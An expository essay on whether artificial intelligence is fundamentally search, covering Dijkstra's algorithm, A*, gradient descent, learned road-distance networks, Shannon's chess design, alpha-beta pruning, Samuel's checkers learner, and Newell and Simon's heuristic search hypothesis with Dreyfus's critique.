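# Is all of AI search? Pathfinding, game-tree search and deep learning under one description

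## What search and function fitting mean

Artificial intelligence has long used two methods to solve problems, search and function fitting. In search, a program works through possible solutions, checks them against a goal and returns one that meets it. Route planners and classic chess programs work this way. In function fitting, a developer starts from a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the formula's outputs match a collection of examples. Image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots are built with function fitting.

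Researchers disagree about whether search and function fitting are two things or one. Many teachers of the subject treat both as search. David Poole and Alan Mackworth write in *Problem Solving as Search*, part of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, that "Search underlies much of artificial intelligence", and a 1998 University of Washington course slide has the title *AI = Representation + Search*. On this view, a route planner searches through routes, a chess program through lines of play, and a training procedure through settings of the adjustable numbers. Critics answer that a trained network turns an input into an output by fixed arithmetic, without generating or comparing alternatives, so the word "search" hides how it differs from a program that does both. The difference affects some practical questions, such as whether extra computing time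 on a question improves the answer, and what happens when the world changes after training.

### Search problems

*State Spaces*, by Poole and Mackworth, defines a search problem by listing its parts, and most courses use some version of the list. The parts are a start state, a set of actions available in each state, a rule giving the state each action leads to, a goal test that returns true for any state that counts as solved, and usually a cost for ranking solutions. *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004), a set of MIT recitation slides, uses the example of a drive across Romania. The start is Arad, the first options are the roads to Zerind and Sibiu, the goal test is being at Bucharest, and each path has a cost. The search space is the set of candidate solutions, here the possible routes. An optimal solution is one that no other beats on cost, though a user may accept any solution whose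 cost is within, say, 10% of the optimum.

A state has to contain everything that affects what can happen next and whether the goal is met. On a plain map, location is enough. Poole and Mackworth describe a video game in which a character must collect four coins with a tank that holds 20 units of fuel. Each square of the grid corresponds to up to 336 states, because there are 21 possible fuel levels and 16 possible sets of collected coins. The search formulation also assumes that the solver has a complete, correct map and that every action has a known effect.

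The goal test matters most for the dispute. Someone who sets a problem can often specify how to recognize a solution without knowing how to produce one, and search fills that gap. Search in this sense is a computation that runs entirely over an internal model, unlike a web search, which retrieves documents, or looking for lost keys, which happens out in the world.

An example map has four junctions, Home, Bridge, Market and Station, and five roads: Home–Bridge (2 km), Home–Market (5 km), Bridge–Market (2 km), Bridge–Station (7 km) and Market–Station (3 km). The task is to find the shortest route from Home to Station. Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, keeps a list of the junctions reached so far, with the shortest distance found to each, and repeatedly extends the search from the nearest one it has not yet processed.

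1. From Home it reaches Bridge at 2 km and Market at 5 km.
2. Bridge is nearest. Going through Bridge cuts Market to 4 km and reaches Station at 9 km.
3. Market is now nearest. Going through Market cuts Station to 7 km.
4. Station is the nearest junction left, the goal test returns true, and the program returns Home–Bridge–Market–Station, 7 km.

The program had a working 9 km route after the second step and kept going, because a shorter one was still possible. This is explicit search: a procedure that generates candidates, evaluates them, and uses the results to decide what to generate next or what to return. (The better-known A* algorithm adds an estimate of the distance remaining, so that promising junctions come first.)

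### Fitting a function to examples

Function fitting starts from examples with known answers. Suppose a program estimates road distance by multiplying straight-line distance by a number *w*, its only parameter. The examples are two measured trips, one 2 km in a straight line and 3 km by road, the other 4 km in a straight line and 5 km by road.

A loss is a number that measures how badly the current parameters fit the examples. Averaging the squared errors gives

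L(w) = ½[(2w − 3)² + (4w − 5)²].

At *w* = 1 the program underestimates both trips by 1 km and the loss is 1. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Here it is −6, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.02, *w* goes from 1 to 1.12 and the loss falls to 0.42. The next step takes *w* to 1.19. The steps shrink as *w* nears 1.3, where the slope is zero. The loss there is still 0.1, because no single multiplier fits both trips.

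Fitting a straight line doesn't require gradient descent. In his lecture slides *Supervised Learning*, Prince notes that a formula gives the best line directly, and that a programmer could also try every combination of slope and intercept. He adds that neither method works for a model with a million parameters.

Neural networks are models of that size and larger. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (the parameters), adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common such function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Running an input through all the layers to get an output is called the forward pass. In a plain network like this, the forward pass is the same sequence of arithmetic operations for every input.

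In *Feedforward Neural Networks*, Poole and Mackworth set the weights of a tiny network by hand so that it computes "if x then y else z" for yes-or-no inputs written as 1 and 0. The first unit computes x + y − 1 and the second computes z − x, with negative results replaced by zero. The output layer multiplies both by 10, adds them, subtracts 5 and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. For x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, the units give 1 and 0, the total is 5, and the output is 0.993, which is close to 1, or "yes". They then trained a network of the same shape from random weights. It ended up with quite different weights and came within 1% of the right answers in the worst case. They remark that it is difficult to explain why even a network this small works.

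A learned function should perform well on new cases, not only on the examples it was fitted to. This is called generalization. In *Learning Issues*, Poole and Mackworth describe two learners. One assumes that the only negatives are those it has seen, and the other assumes the same about positives. Both classify every training example correctly, but they disagree about every other case. The usual way to estimate generalization is to hold some examples back for testing. Poole and Mackworth also trained a network with 512 hidden units and about 407,000 parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It scored 98.4% on the training images and 97.0% on 10,000 images it had not seen.

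Training time is when a procedure adjusts a system's parameters, and run time is when the finished system is used on a new case. Much of the confusion about search comes from mixing up the two.

### One route question, three solvers

Dijkstra's algorithm does all its computation at run time. Another solver could use a stored table. For the four-junction map, someone computes the six shortest distances and the first turn for each pair once, and every later question is a look-up. The problem is the table's size, since the full US road network has 23.9 million junctions and therefore about 286 trillion pairs.

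The third solver is a trained network. In *An Empirical Survey and Benchmark of Learned Distance Indexes for Road Networks*, Choudhary, Rayhan and colleagues (2026) compared ten machine-learning methods on 13 real road networks. The most accurate, LandmarkNN, takes in the coordinates of the two endpoints and the distance from each to a set of landmark junctions. Two hidden layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, turn these into a single estimated distance. Choudhary and colleagues note that "Inference involves no graph traversal", which means the network doesn't follow any roads at run time and does the same amount of arithmetic for a long trip as for a short one.

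On seven city maps, with questions drawn from records of real trips, LandmarkNN's average error ranged from 0.74% in Chicago to 4.25% in Beijing, or about 425 m on a 10 km trip. Its errors on the five largest maps were at most 0.22%, but the city figures are the better guide because the large-map test was easier. Every question in that test had a landmark junction at one end, and the map of the whole United States had only as many questions as junctions, enough for about one landmark.

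So the three can agree, or nearly agree, on how far it is to the station. If a road closes, Dijkstra's algorithm can run on the altered map, but the table needs recomputing and most of the networks in the benchmark need retraining. The network's favourable results are also limited to estimating distances, since it does not give routes. To get a route from it, a program would have to compare the neighbouring junctions at every step, which is itself a little search.

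*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that a network need not be just a compressed form of the table. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on one fixed map in which many separate paths of equal length fan out from a single root. Training covered every link but only 75% of the paths, and for those paths only the correct first step. Given the far end of one of the remaining paths, the network named the first step from the root with up to 100% accuracy, on maps of up to 50,000 points. With a table of links, finding that step would have meant following the path back one link at a time, for up to ten links. The network had instead given points on the same path similar internal coordinates, so the right first step was the one closest to the far end. This worked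 for a map learned in training, but in earlier studies that put a new map of this kind in the prompt, networks of the same type failed even on small maps.

A network also doesn't have to minimise path length. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that small transformers trained only on shortest paths of three to five steps produced accurate paths of more than ten steps. The paper suggests that the networks favour probable paths over strictly shortest ones.

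Working systems often combine search and function fitting. In *GenMRP* (2026), an industrial navigation system, a network sets a cost for each road and Dijkstra's algorithm, run from both ends at once, finds the route. Dijkstra's algorithm has no usable gradient, so the developers trained the network by having it choose among routes prepared in advance. *FlexPath* (2026) comes closer to doing without search. Its network reads a grid map, and the network's raw output contains a valid path 99.1% of the time, against 89.2% for TransPath, an earlier network. The developers still pass that output to a search program, and the resulting paths cost 0.2% more than the optimum.

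### Three claims under one sentence

"AI is search" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them often passes as an argument for another.

**The system searches at run time.** This is true of Dijkstra's algorithm and false of the table. It is almost certainly false of LandmarkNN, which has only a few layers. *FlexPath* searches in its second stage. A network with a hundred layers does enough arithmetic in sequence that it could in principle lay out options and compare them internally, so finding out whether it searches takes experiments on its internal computations.

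Training looks a good deal like an explicit search through parameters. In the example above, gradient descent tried w = 1, then 1.12, then 1.19, and used the loss at each point to choose the next. However, it holds only one candidate at a time, and it picks the direction from the slope rather than by comparing rivals. If fitting does count as search, LandmarkNN depends on search twice before it is asked anything: once in the fitting, and once in the landmark distances it takes as input, which typically come from a classical search over the map. It still does no searching when it answers a question. Specialists use the term direct optimization for working out each answer afresh, and amortized optimization for learning a function beforehand that gives the answers with little computation.

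**Its behaviour can be described as finding something in a set.** We can call this a search description. It fits Dijkstra's algorithm, the table and the network equally well, since each picks a distance out of all possible distances. It also fits sorting. A program that sorts ten names picks the alphabetical order out of 3,628,800 possible orders, yet the standard merge sort needs at most 25 comparisons and never tests a complete order against the goal. *Searching State Space*, a set of Temple University course notes, gives sorting as its example of a problem where a human-designed algorithm makes search unnecessary, and recommends first asking whether a process can "be naturally represented as state-space search". The word "naturally" matters because almost any process can be represented that way with enough effort.

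The later sections test each claim separately because each depends on different evidence. The run-time claim depends on what a program computes between receiving a question and answering it. The training claim depends on how fitting procedures move through parameter settings. A description of a system as search is harder to refute, but we can test it by checking whether it predicts anything about the system that a plainer description would miss.

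## Route finding and game trees, 1950 to 1975

Chess programs and route planners started out as separate projects, but both take a situation, work out which situations lie one step away, and repeat. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon offered chess as a first exercise for machines that would later do more useful work, such as routing telephone calls. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, introduced the A* algorithm. It also mentions telephone routing, along with mazes, circuit boards and theorem proving, as a problem of finding a path, and it cites a checkers program as earlier work on cutting down search.

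Hart, Nilsson and Raphael assumed that the solver is given only the start state and a rule that produces any state's successors, the states one step away. The solver applies the rule to generate as much of the map of states as the search needs. A computer can store a whole road map, but it cannot store every possible chess position, which Shannon estimated to number roughly 10^43, so only this implicit form works for both route finding and chess. The three researchers believed, but did not claim to have shown, that many other AI problems of their day could be described in the same way.

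*Tree search* (1973), from John McCarthy's Stanford course notes, gives a single search function that a programmer adapts to a new problem by writing three small functions to generate the successors of a state, recognise a state that ends the search, and recognise a dead end.

### Breadth-first search and A*

Expanding a state means generating its successors. Breadth-first search expands the start, then every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. Edward Moore's 1957 method for mazes used this order.

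A robot is on a grid of 25 cells, with columns and rows numbered 0 to 4. It starts at column 0, row 2, written (0,2), and has to reach (4,2). It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and a wall blocks (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3). Without the wall, the shortest route would take four steps. The wall forces the robot to go through the top or bottom row, so the shortest route takes eight.

Breadth-first search expands the start, then three cells at distance 1, four at distance 2, two each at distances 3, 4 and 5, four at distance 6 and three at distance 7. That is 21 cells before it gets to the goal at distance 8. The grid has 22 free cells, so the search expands every one except the goal.

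A* also uses an estimate of the distance remaining. It ranks every cell *n* by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is the heuristic, the estimated cost of getting from *n* to the goal. Their sum estimates the length of the whole trip through *n*. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Put the start on a list of open cells.
2. Take the open cell with the smallest f. Break ties any way at all, except that the goal always wins one.
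3. If that cell is the goal, stop and trace the path back.
4. Otherwise close the cell, compute f for its successors and add them to the list, updating any cell for which a cheaper path has turned up. Return to step 2.

On the grid, a suitable h is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal, ignoring the wall. Each entry here is written as g + h = f.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
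|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2+6 = 8 | 3+5 = 8 | 4+4 = 8 | 5+3 = 8 | 6+2 = 8 |
| Row 1 | 1+5 = 6 | 2+4 = 6 | wall | 6+2 = 8 | 7+1 = 8 |
| Row 2 | start, 0+4 = 4 | 1+3 = 4 | wall | 7+1 = 8 | goal, 8+0 = 8 |
| Row 3 | 1+5 = 6 | 2+4 = 6 | wall | 6+2 = 8 | 7+1 = 8 |
| Row 4 | 2+6 = 8 | 3+5 = 8 | 4+4 = 8 | 5+3 = 8 | 6+2 = 8 |

A* first heads straight for the wall because h ignores it. It expands the six cells with f below 8, all of them on the near side. Every other free cell has an f of exactly 8, so the total now depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the cell with the smallest h, it goes round one end of the wall and expands five more cells, for a total of 11. In the worst case the total is 19. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael expected such ties to matter little in practice, since they should arise only near the end of a search. On a grid with equal steps they arise early and can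 remove nearly all of the saving.

Breadth-first search is a special case of A*. When h is zero everywhere and every step has length 1, A* expands cells in breadth-first order.

A* returns a shortest route as long as h never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose it were about to stop with a route longer than the best one. Some cell on the best route must still be waiting on the list, with the shortest path to it already found. The g of that cell is exact and its h is not too high, so its f is at most the length of the best route. The f of the goal is the length of the longer route, since h is zero there. A* always takes the cell with the smallest f, so it would have taken the waiting cell before the goal.

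One overestimate can break A*'s guarantee of finding the shortest route. On the four-junction map of the previous section, suppose h gives 6 km for Market, twice its true distance from Station, and the correct 5 km for Bridge. After A* expands Bridge, the estimated total is 4 + 6 = 10 km for Market and 9 + 0 = 9 km for Station. A* therefore selects Station next and returns the 9 km route instead of the 7 km one.

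Leaving out g can also make the program miss the shortest route. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael developed the method for Shakey, a mobile robot. According to Wikipedia's article on the A* search algorithm, Nilsson originally proposed a program guided only by h, the estimated distance to the goal. Raphael suggested using the sum g + h, and Hart worked out the conditions on h. On the same small map, with every estimate exact, a program that uses h alone goes to Market first because Market is nearer to Station, and returns the 8 km route Home–Market–Station.

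The 1968 paper also includes a theorem comparing A* with other methods that guarantee a shortest route. If h never drops between neighbouring cells by more than the length of the step, any such method that uses no more information about the remaining distance must expand every cell that A* expands, ties aside. The theorem counts only expansions, and Hart, Nilsson and Raphael pointed out that a good h may itself take time to compute. They also noted that someone content with a nearly shortest route might do better with an h that is sometimes too high.

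### Shannon's chess machine

Shannon showed that two methods of playing perfect chess are both infeasible. In the first, a machine calculates every line of play to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves per position, one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120. At a million lines a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years. In the second, the machine looks up the right move in a dictionary of all positions, the stored table of the previous section, which would need 10^43 entries.

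Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead and then scoring the positions reached. The scoring formula, called an evaluation function, replaces playing the game to its end. His example gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It deducts half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the other side's total, calculated the same way. He called the half-point and tenth-point values "merely the writer's rough estimate".

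Minimax takes the opponent's replies into account, rather than choosing the move that could lead to the highest score, because the opponent chooses the reply. The program assumes that White picks the move with the highest value and Black the reply with the lowest, and works backwards from the scored positions to the present one. Shannon illustrated this with three moves for White and three replies to each, where the three moves had values of +1, −7 and −6. The nine scores below are invented to give the same values.

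| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +3, +5 | −7 |
| C | +2, −6, +8 | −6 |

White plays A. The +8 under C is the best score anywhere in the tree, and White will never see it unless Black blunders.

Shannon criticized programs that follow every line to a fixed depth, which he called type A. Looking three moves ahead for each side means about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at a microsecond each. The program would also stop at misleading positions, such as halfway through an exchange of queens, when White appears to be a queen ahead. His type B program would follow captures and checks until the position settled, and would drop unpromising moves early. Shannon drew on the work of the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud. In one position, a master considered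 44 positions across 16 lines.

Dropping moves is risky because a strong move often looks bad at first, as when a player offers a piece that the opponent cannot safely take. Shannon acknowledged this risk, and Marsland still regarded most methods for dropping moves as unreliable in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986).

### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can skip some moves without changing the result. In the nine-score example, suppose that the program has finished with move A and given it a score of +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse, and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, which is better than +1, so the program checks the second reply, which scores −6 and rules C out. The program reaches the same answer as minimax after scoring six of the nine positions.

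In alpha-beta pruning, alpha is the value White can already be sure of, beta is the value Black can already be sure of, and the program abandons a position as soon as its value can no longer fall between them.

McCarthy thought of the idea in 1956. According to Yobiduck (2021), a blog whose author tracked down the original memos for a thesis on computer chess, he thought it was a rule of thumb that might sometimes give the wrong move. Timothy Hart and Daniel Edwards, two programmers at MIT, gave the first detailed description in *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm* (1961). In their worked example, the program examines 27 of 40 positions. (Timothy Hart is not the Hart of A*.) They revised the memo in 1963 as *The α-β Heuristic*. Despite the new name, the method never changes the result. The heuristic part is the order in which the program tries the moves.

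How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. With the worst order, it saves nothing. If it examines the best move first in every position, it scores only 2b^(n/2) − 1 end positions instead of b^n, where b is the branching factor and n is an even number of turns, counting each player's move as one. Hart and Edwards credited this theorem to a colleague named Levin and gave no proof, instead referring readers to him for a hand-waving demonstration. Marsland gives the average branching factor of chess as about 35, which leads to these numbers.

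| Turns ahead | All end positions | Fewest that alpha-beta must score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 3,001,249 |

The 2,449 end positions come from two proofs. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, a program needs to examine one good move at each of White's two turns and all 35 replies at each of Black's, which gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 end positions. Proving that Black can hold White to the same score takes another 1,225, with the roles reversed. The two sets share one position, the one reached when both sides play their best, so the total is 2,449.

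Perfect ordering would require knowing the best move in every position, which is what the search is meant to find. Programs therefore estimate the order, either by trying captures first or by running a shorter search and starting with the move it rated best. *Game trees* (1973), another chapter of McCarthy's notes, recommends such short preliminary searches. McCarthy also remarks that the early chess programs did not use alpha-beta, even though human players plainly do, and attributes the omission to "a failure of self-observation".

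In both alpha-beta and A*, a good guess about where to look shortens the search, and a bad one lengthens it without changing the answer, as long as A* never overestimates the remaining distance.

### Finding a path and choosing a move

The two searches are less alike in what they return. The solution to a route problem is a path. The robot on the grid needs a list of eight moves, and anyone can check the list by following it. McCarthy's notes describe a game search as looking for "a strategy that will lead to a win regardless" of the opponent's play. A strategy must answer every reply. For eight turns of chess with 35 options each, that means one opening move, 35 answers to Black's possible replies, then 1,225 and 42,875 answers at White's next two turns, or 44,136 moves in all. Checking the strategy means going through all of Black's options.

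A route planner can find the whole route in one search if its map is right, whereas a chess program plays one move, waits for the reply and searches again from the new position.

Another difference is that A* stops when it reaches the goal, so the route it returns ends at the station. A chess search that stops after four or eight turns seldom gets as far as checkmate. It returns the move with the best score under a formula that somebody wrote, and that move may not win. Both problems can fairly be described as a search for a goal, but this doesn't fully describe what the chess program computes, because it leaves out the scoring, on which the quality of the move depends.

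A* and Shannon's chess program both estimate what lies beyond the point they have reached, but they use the estimates differently. A*'s estimate, h, only sets the order in which it explores routes, and A* replaces it with true distances as it goes. The chess program chooses its move using the estimated scores, so if Shannon's formula is wrong about a position at the edge of the search, the program may play the wrong move. Faster pruning shortens the search but doesn't correct that error.

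Marsland describes a bad case of this, the horizon effect. Black will lose its queen whatever it does, but it can delay the loss by offering four pawns in turn, each of which White's bishop takes. The offers and captures use up eight turns. A program that looks eight turns ahead and then scores the position finds the queen still on the board, so it gives away four pawns to save a queen it will lose anyway.

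An exact evaluation function would remove the problem and nearly all of the search. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. Otherwise that player can win. A machine with this rule needs to look only one move ahead to play perfectly. Chess has no known rule of this kind that a machine could use, so the program uses an approximate formula and looks ahead to compensate for its errors. Someone has to supply this formula, and the better it is, the less look-ahead the program needs for the same strength.

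### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon suggested that a higher-level program might adjust the coefficients of the formula according to the results of games, though he doubted that any method yet devised was practical. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a checkers program that did something similar. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to play better checkers than its programmer.

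The part of the program that played the game followed Shannon's design. It looked at least three turns ahead, and further when there were captures to resolve, up to 20 turns. It then chose its move by minimax. Samuel tried two ways of making the program improve.

In rote learning, the program stored the positions it met in play with the scores its search had given them. In the terms of the previous section, this is a partial table filled in by search. When a later search reached a stored position three turns ahead, it used the stored score, which already reflected three turns of look-ahead, so the program in effect looked six turns ahead. The memory tape grew to about 53,000 positions. The program learned to open well and to recognise won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that it would need a tape at least 20 times as large.

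Samuel's other method, which he called generalization, was function fitting. The score of a position was a weighted sum of measured features, such as mobility and control of the centre. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and had to find their weights, including the signs. After each of its moves, it compared the score that the formula had given directly to an earlier position with the score from a look-ahead search at the current position. If the later score was higher, the formula had presumably scored the earlier position too low, so the features that had counted in that position's favour deserved more weight. Samuel adjusted the weights using running correlations and rounded them to powers of 2, so the method was not gradient descent. The later score was the target, as the measured distance was in the road example.

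Samuel's checkers program generated its own training targets by searching ahead with the same scoring formula it was trying to correct. Samuel recognized that this seemed circular, but argued that the formula's faults matter less the further ahead the search goes, so a score brought back from several turns away is a better guide than one read directly off the board. He also kept the weight on the piece count fixed, because otherwise the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Reversing the sign of that weight would have made the program learn to lose its pieces as efficiently as possible.

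During training, one copy of the program, Alpha, changed its weights as it played against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel described the training as an attempt to find "the highest point in multidimensional scoring space", where the program could get stuck on lower peaks. To get off such a peak, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero after Alpha had failed three times. So the program in the 1959 paper searches when it plays and fits its evaluation function to examples, and Samuel describes the fitting as a search through possible weights.

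After Samuel's checkers program had played 28 games against itself, people who tried it called it a better-than-average player. That assessment rests on a short series of games and informal opinions, and the program still could not win the ending with two kings against one in the double corner. In 1967 Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program looked much further ahead, made full use of alpha-beta and played much better, though checkers masters still beat it.

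Samuel later judged his learning method more harshly. *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), a draft epilogue to the two papers, calls the method hill climbing and its success "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit". He now wanted to get checkers masters to explain why bad moves were bad, and to put their reasons into the program. He also observed that the best chess programs of the time used no learning and relied on faster machines to search deeper. IBM's Deep Blue still worked broadly this way when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

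## The 1976 claim that problem solving is search, and its critics

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon based a general claim about intelligence on the method shared by A*, the chess programs and Samuel's checkers player. They had worked together since the 1950s on programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and in October 1975 they received the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their award lecture, was printed in 1976 and proposes two hypotheses.

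Newell and Simon's first hypothesis concerns physical symbol systems, which are machines that store patterns that can stand for objects or procedures, and that create, change, copy and delete those patterns. General-purpose computers come very close to this definition. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

The second, the heuristic search hypothesis, is about how the system does this: "A physical symbol system exercises its intelligence in problem solving by search". Newell and Simon used "search" to mean generating structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. They argued that computers and people have to search because their resources are limited and they can do only a little at a time, whereas a machine that could examine every branch of an exponentially growing tree at once would never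 have to choose where to look. They based both hypotheses on twenty years of experience with programs and on studies of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and they knew of no way to prove either by logic.

### A test and a generator

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognize it if they found it. Newell and Simon answered that stating a problem means specifying a test that solutions pass and a generator that produces candidates. Solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. Someone has a problem if they can apply the test but their generator doesn't immediately produce a solution.

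In chess, a program can easily generate legal moves and test for checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

According to the lecture, intelligence requires three conditions beyond having a test and a generator. The solutions must not be scattered at random among the candidates, the pattern in their distribution must be detectable, and the generator must be able to change its behaviour according to the pattern it detects.

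Suppose a bicycle lock has four dials of ten digits. If the lock is well made, a thief has 10,000 combinations to try and can do no better than chance, however clever. But if each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit, a thief who hears the click and then moves to the next dial needs at most 40 settings. If the lock is silent, or the thief can't hear the clicks or ignores them, the maximum goes back to 10,000. Newell and Simon said that in the random case no system could show more intelligence than any other, though one might have better luck.

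### Problems that need little search

Several of the lecture's own examples involve trying very few alternatives. One is solving the equation AX + B = CX + D, for example 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. An unintelligent generator would produce numbers and test each by substitution. A better one compares the equation with the form a solution must have, "X = some number", and removes the differences one at a time.

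1. There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtracting it from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 15.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting it gives 3X = 12.
3. There is an unwanted multiplier on the left. Dividing by it gives X = 4.

Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis, and it was central to their General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957. Every step is legal, so none can lose the solution, and each brings the equation closer to the required form, with a branching factor of one. Newell and Simon admitted that the case might look like a "pathological" example of search, since it had a few trials and no errors.

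Linear programming is similar. The problem is to choose quantities that maximize a total within fixed limits, when everything is proportional. Suppose a workshop earns 3 on each table and 2 on each chair, and can make at most three tables and at most four items in total. The standard simplex method moves between the corners of the region of possible plans. It starts at no tables and no chairs (earning 0), moves to three tables (9), then to three tables and one chair (11), and stops because both neighbouring corners earn less. In a linear problem, a corner with no better neighbour is the best plan overall. A large problem may take a lot of arithmetic, but the method never has to go back and try another branch. The lecture contrasts this with the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, where nobody knew enough about the problem's structure to avoid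 a branching search.

Newell and Simon reported that chess programs built search trees that could reach a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters looked about as far ahead but considered far fewer moves at each step. Newell and Simon attributed the difference to the grandmasters' memory of roughly 50,000 familiar patterns, each linked to moves worth considering.

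The evidence for stored patterns came from memory experiments by Chase and Simon (1973). Chess masters reconstructed positions from real games much better than weaker players did, but the advantage disappeared when the same number of pieces stood on random squares. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who can place 20 or more pieces must be remembering groups of about four, which Chase and Simon called chunks.

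The last of these examples is a puzzle. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, will cover it exactly. If someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 tiles cover the remaining 62 squares? The colours of the squares settle the question without trying any arrangements. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

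Newell and Simon were unsure what to make of this. They suggested that the solver may still have searched, but in "a space of possible representations" rather than a space of tilings. They had no account of how a program would do so.

They also described ways to use what a search had already found to guide the rest of it. Chess programs of the time kept rediscovering the same weakness at different points in the tree. Hans Berliner, a chess programmer, was working on a way to trace a weakness back to the move that caused it, so that the program could predict the same weakness in every position that followed. The HEARSAY speech-recognition program ran separate searches over sounds, words, grammar and meaning, and posted their results on a shared "blackboard" so that findings from one search could rule out hypotheses in the others.

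Newell and Simon concluded from this that search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving, but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. A problem is hard because solving it without the relevant knowledge would take a lot of search. A solver that knows enough goes straight to the answer, and has to search widely only when its knowledge runs out.

### Refining the hypothesis or protecting it

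The hypothesis covers searches of a million branches and searches of only one, so a critic can fairly ask what would count against it. Newell and Simon insisted that their claims were empirical and could be false. They also compared them to the germ theory of disease, which remained valuable even though many diseases are not caused by germs. Such a theory helps researchers decide what to look for even if it has exceptions.

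The algebra and linear programming examples make the hypothesis more precise. Knowledge of a problem's structure reduces the branching factor, so a solver without that knowledge should have to search more or do worse. The chess masters' trouble with random boards fits this prediction, though Chase and Simon measured memory, not the choice of moves.

Including these examples creates a problem, however. The equation can also be solved with the formula X = (D − B)/(A − C), which gives 12/3 = 4. A program that uses the formula generates an expression, modifies it and ends with a solution, so under a loose reading of "generating and progressively modifying" it searches too. It is hard to think of a step-by-step calculation that wouldn't count as search under that reading, so the word adds nothing. The hypothesis has content only if search requires candidates that might turn out to be wrong, and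 the algebra example is then a limiting case with no search left.

Newell and Simon's treatment of the checkerboard looks much more like protecting their claim. By their own definition, a search needs a generator and a test. They could specify neither for representations, and they called the subject "largely unexplored territory". Someone who finds the colouring argument may have tried several ways of seeing the board or remembered a similar puzzle. Without a stated generator, no observation could distinguish the two, so calling the discovery a search was a research proposal and not yet a finding.

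Newell and Simon also counted the absence of serious rivals as evidence for the symbol system hypothesis. They remarked that the older psychological theories were so vague that they could easily be restated in terms of information processing, and they held this against the theories. But if rival theories can be restated this easily in those terms, the terms' success in describing things is weak evidence for them.

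### Dreyfus on what comes before the search

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already attacked the idea of thinking as search in 1965, using Newell and Simon's own evidence. They had recorded people thinking aloud, and one chess player began by remarking that an enemy rook was undefended. He then worked through a line of play in which he would push a pawn, drive back the bishop, give check with the queen and win the rook.

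Dreyfus called the second part "counting out" and accepted that a program could do it. He asked how the player had come to look at the rook. Checking every piece and its possible defenders would use up many of the hundred or so positions that a person considers in choosing a move. Dreyfus also rejected the idea that the player had counted out options unconsciously. He argued that if unconscious counting were fast and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting, and if it were poor, a conscious version of the same process would be no better. He concluded that players first "zero in" on a promising area, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board. He compared this awareness to hearing a clock's ticking, which people notice only when it stops.

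Dreyfus made a similar argument about the General Problem Solver. In one version, for logic puzzles, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw divided the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, which made large changes to a formula, and four "inessential" ones, such as swapping the order of two terms. The program planned with the essential operations and filled in the others afterwards. Dreyfus objected that seeing which operations matter is the part that requires insight, and that the programmers had done it before the program started.

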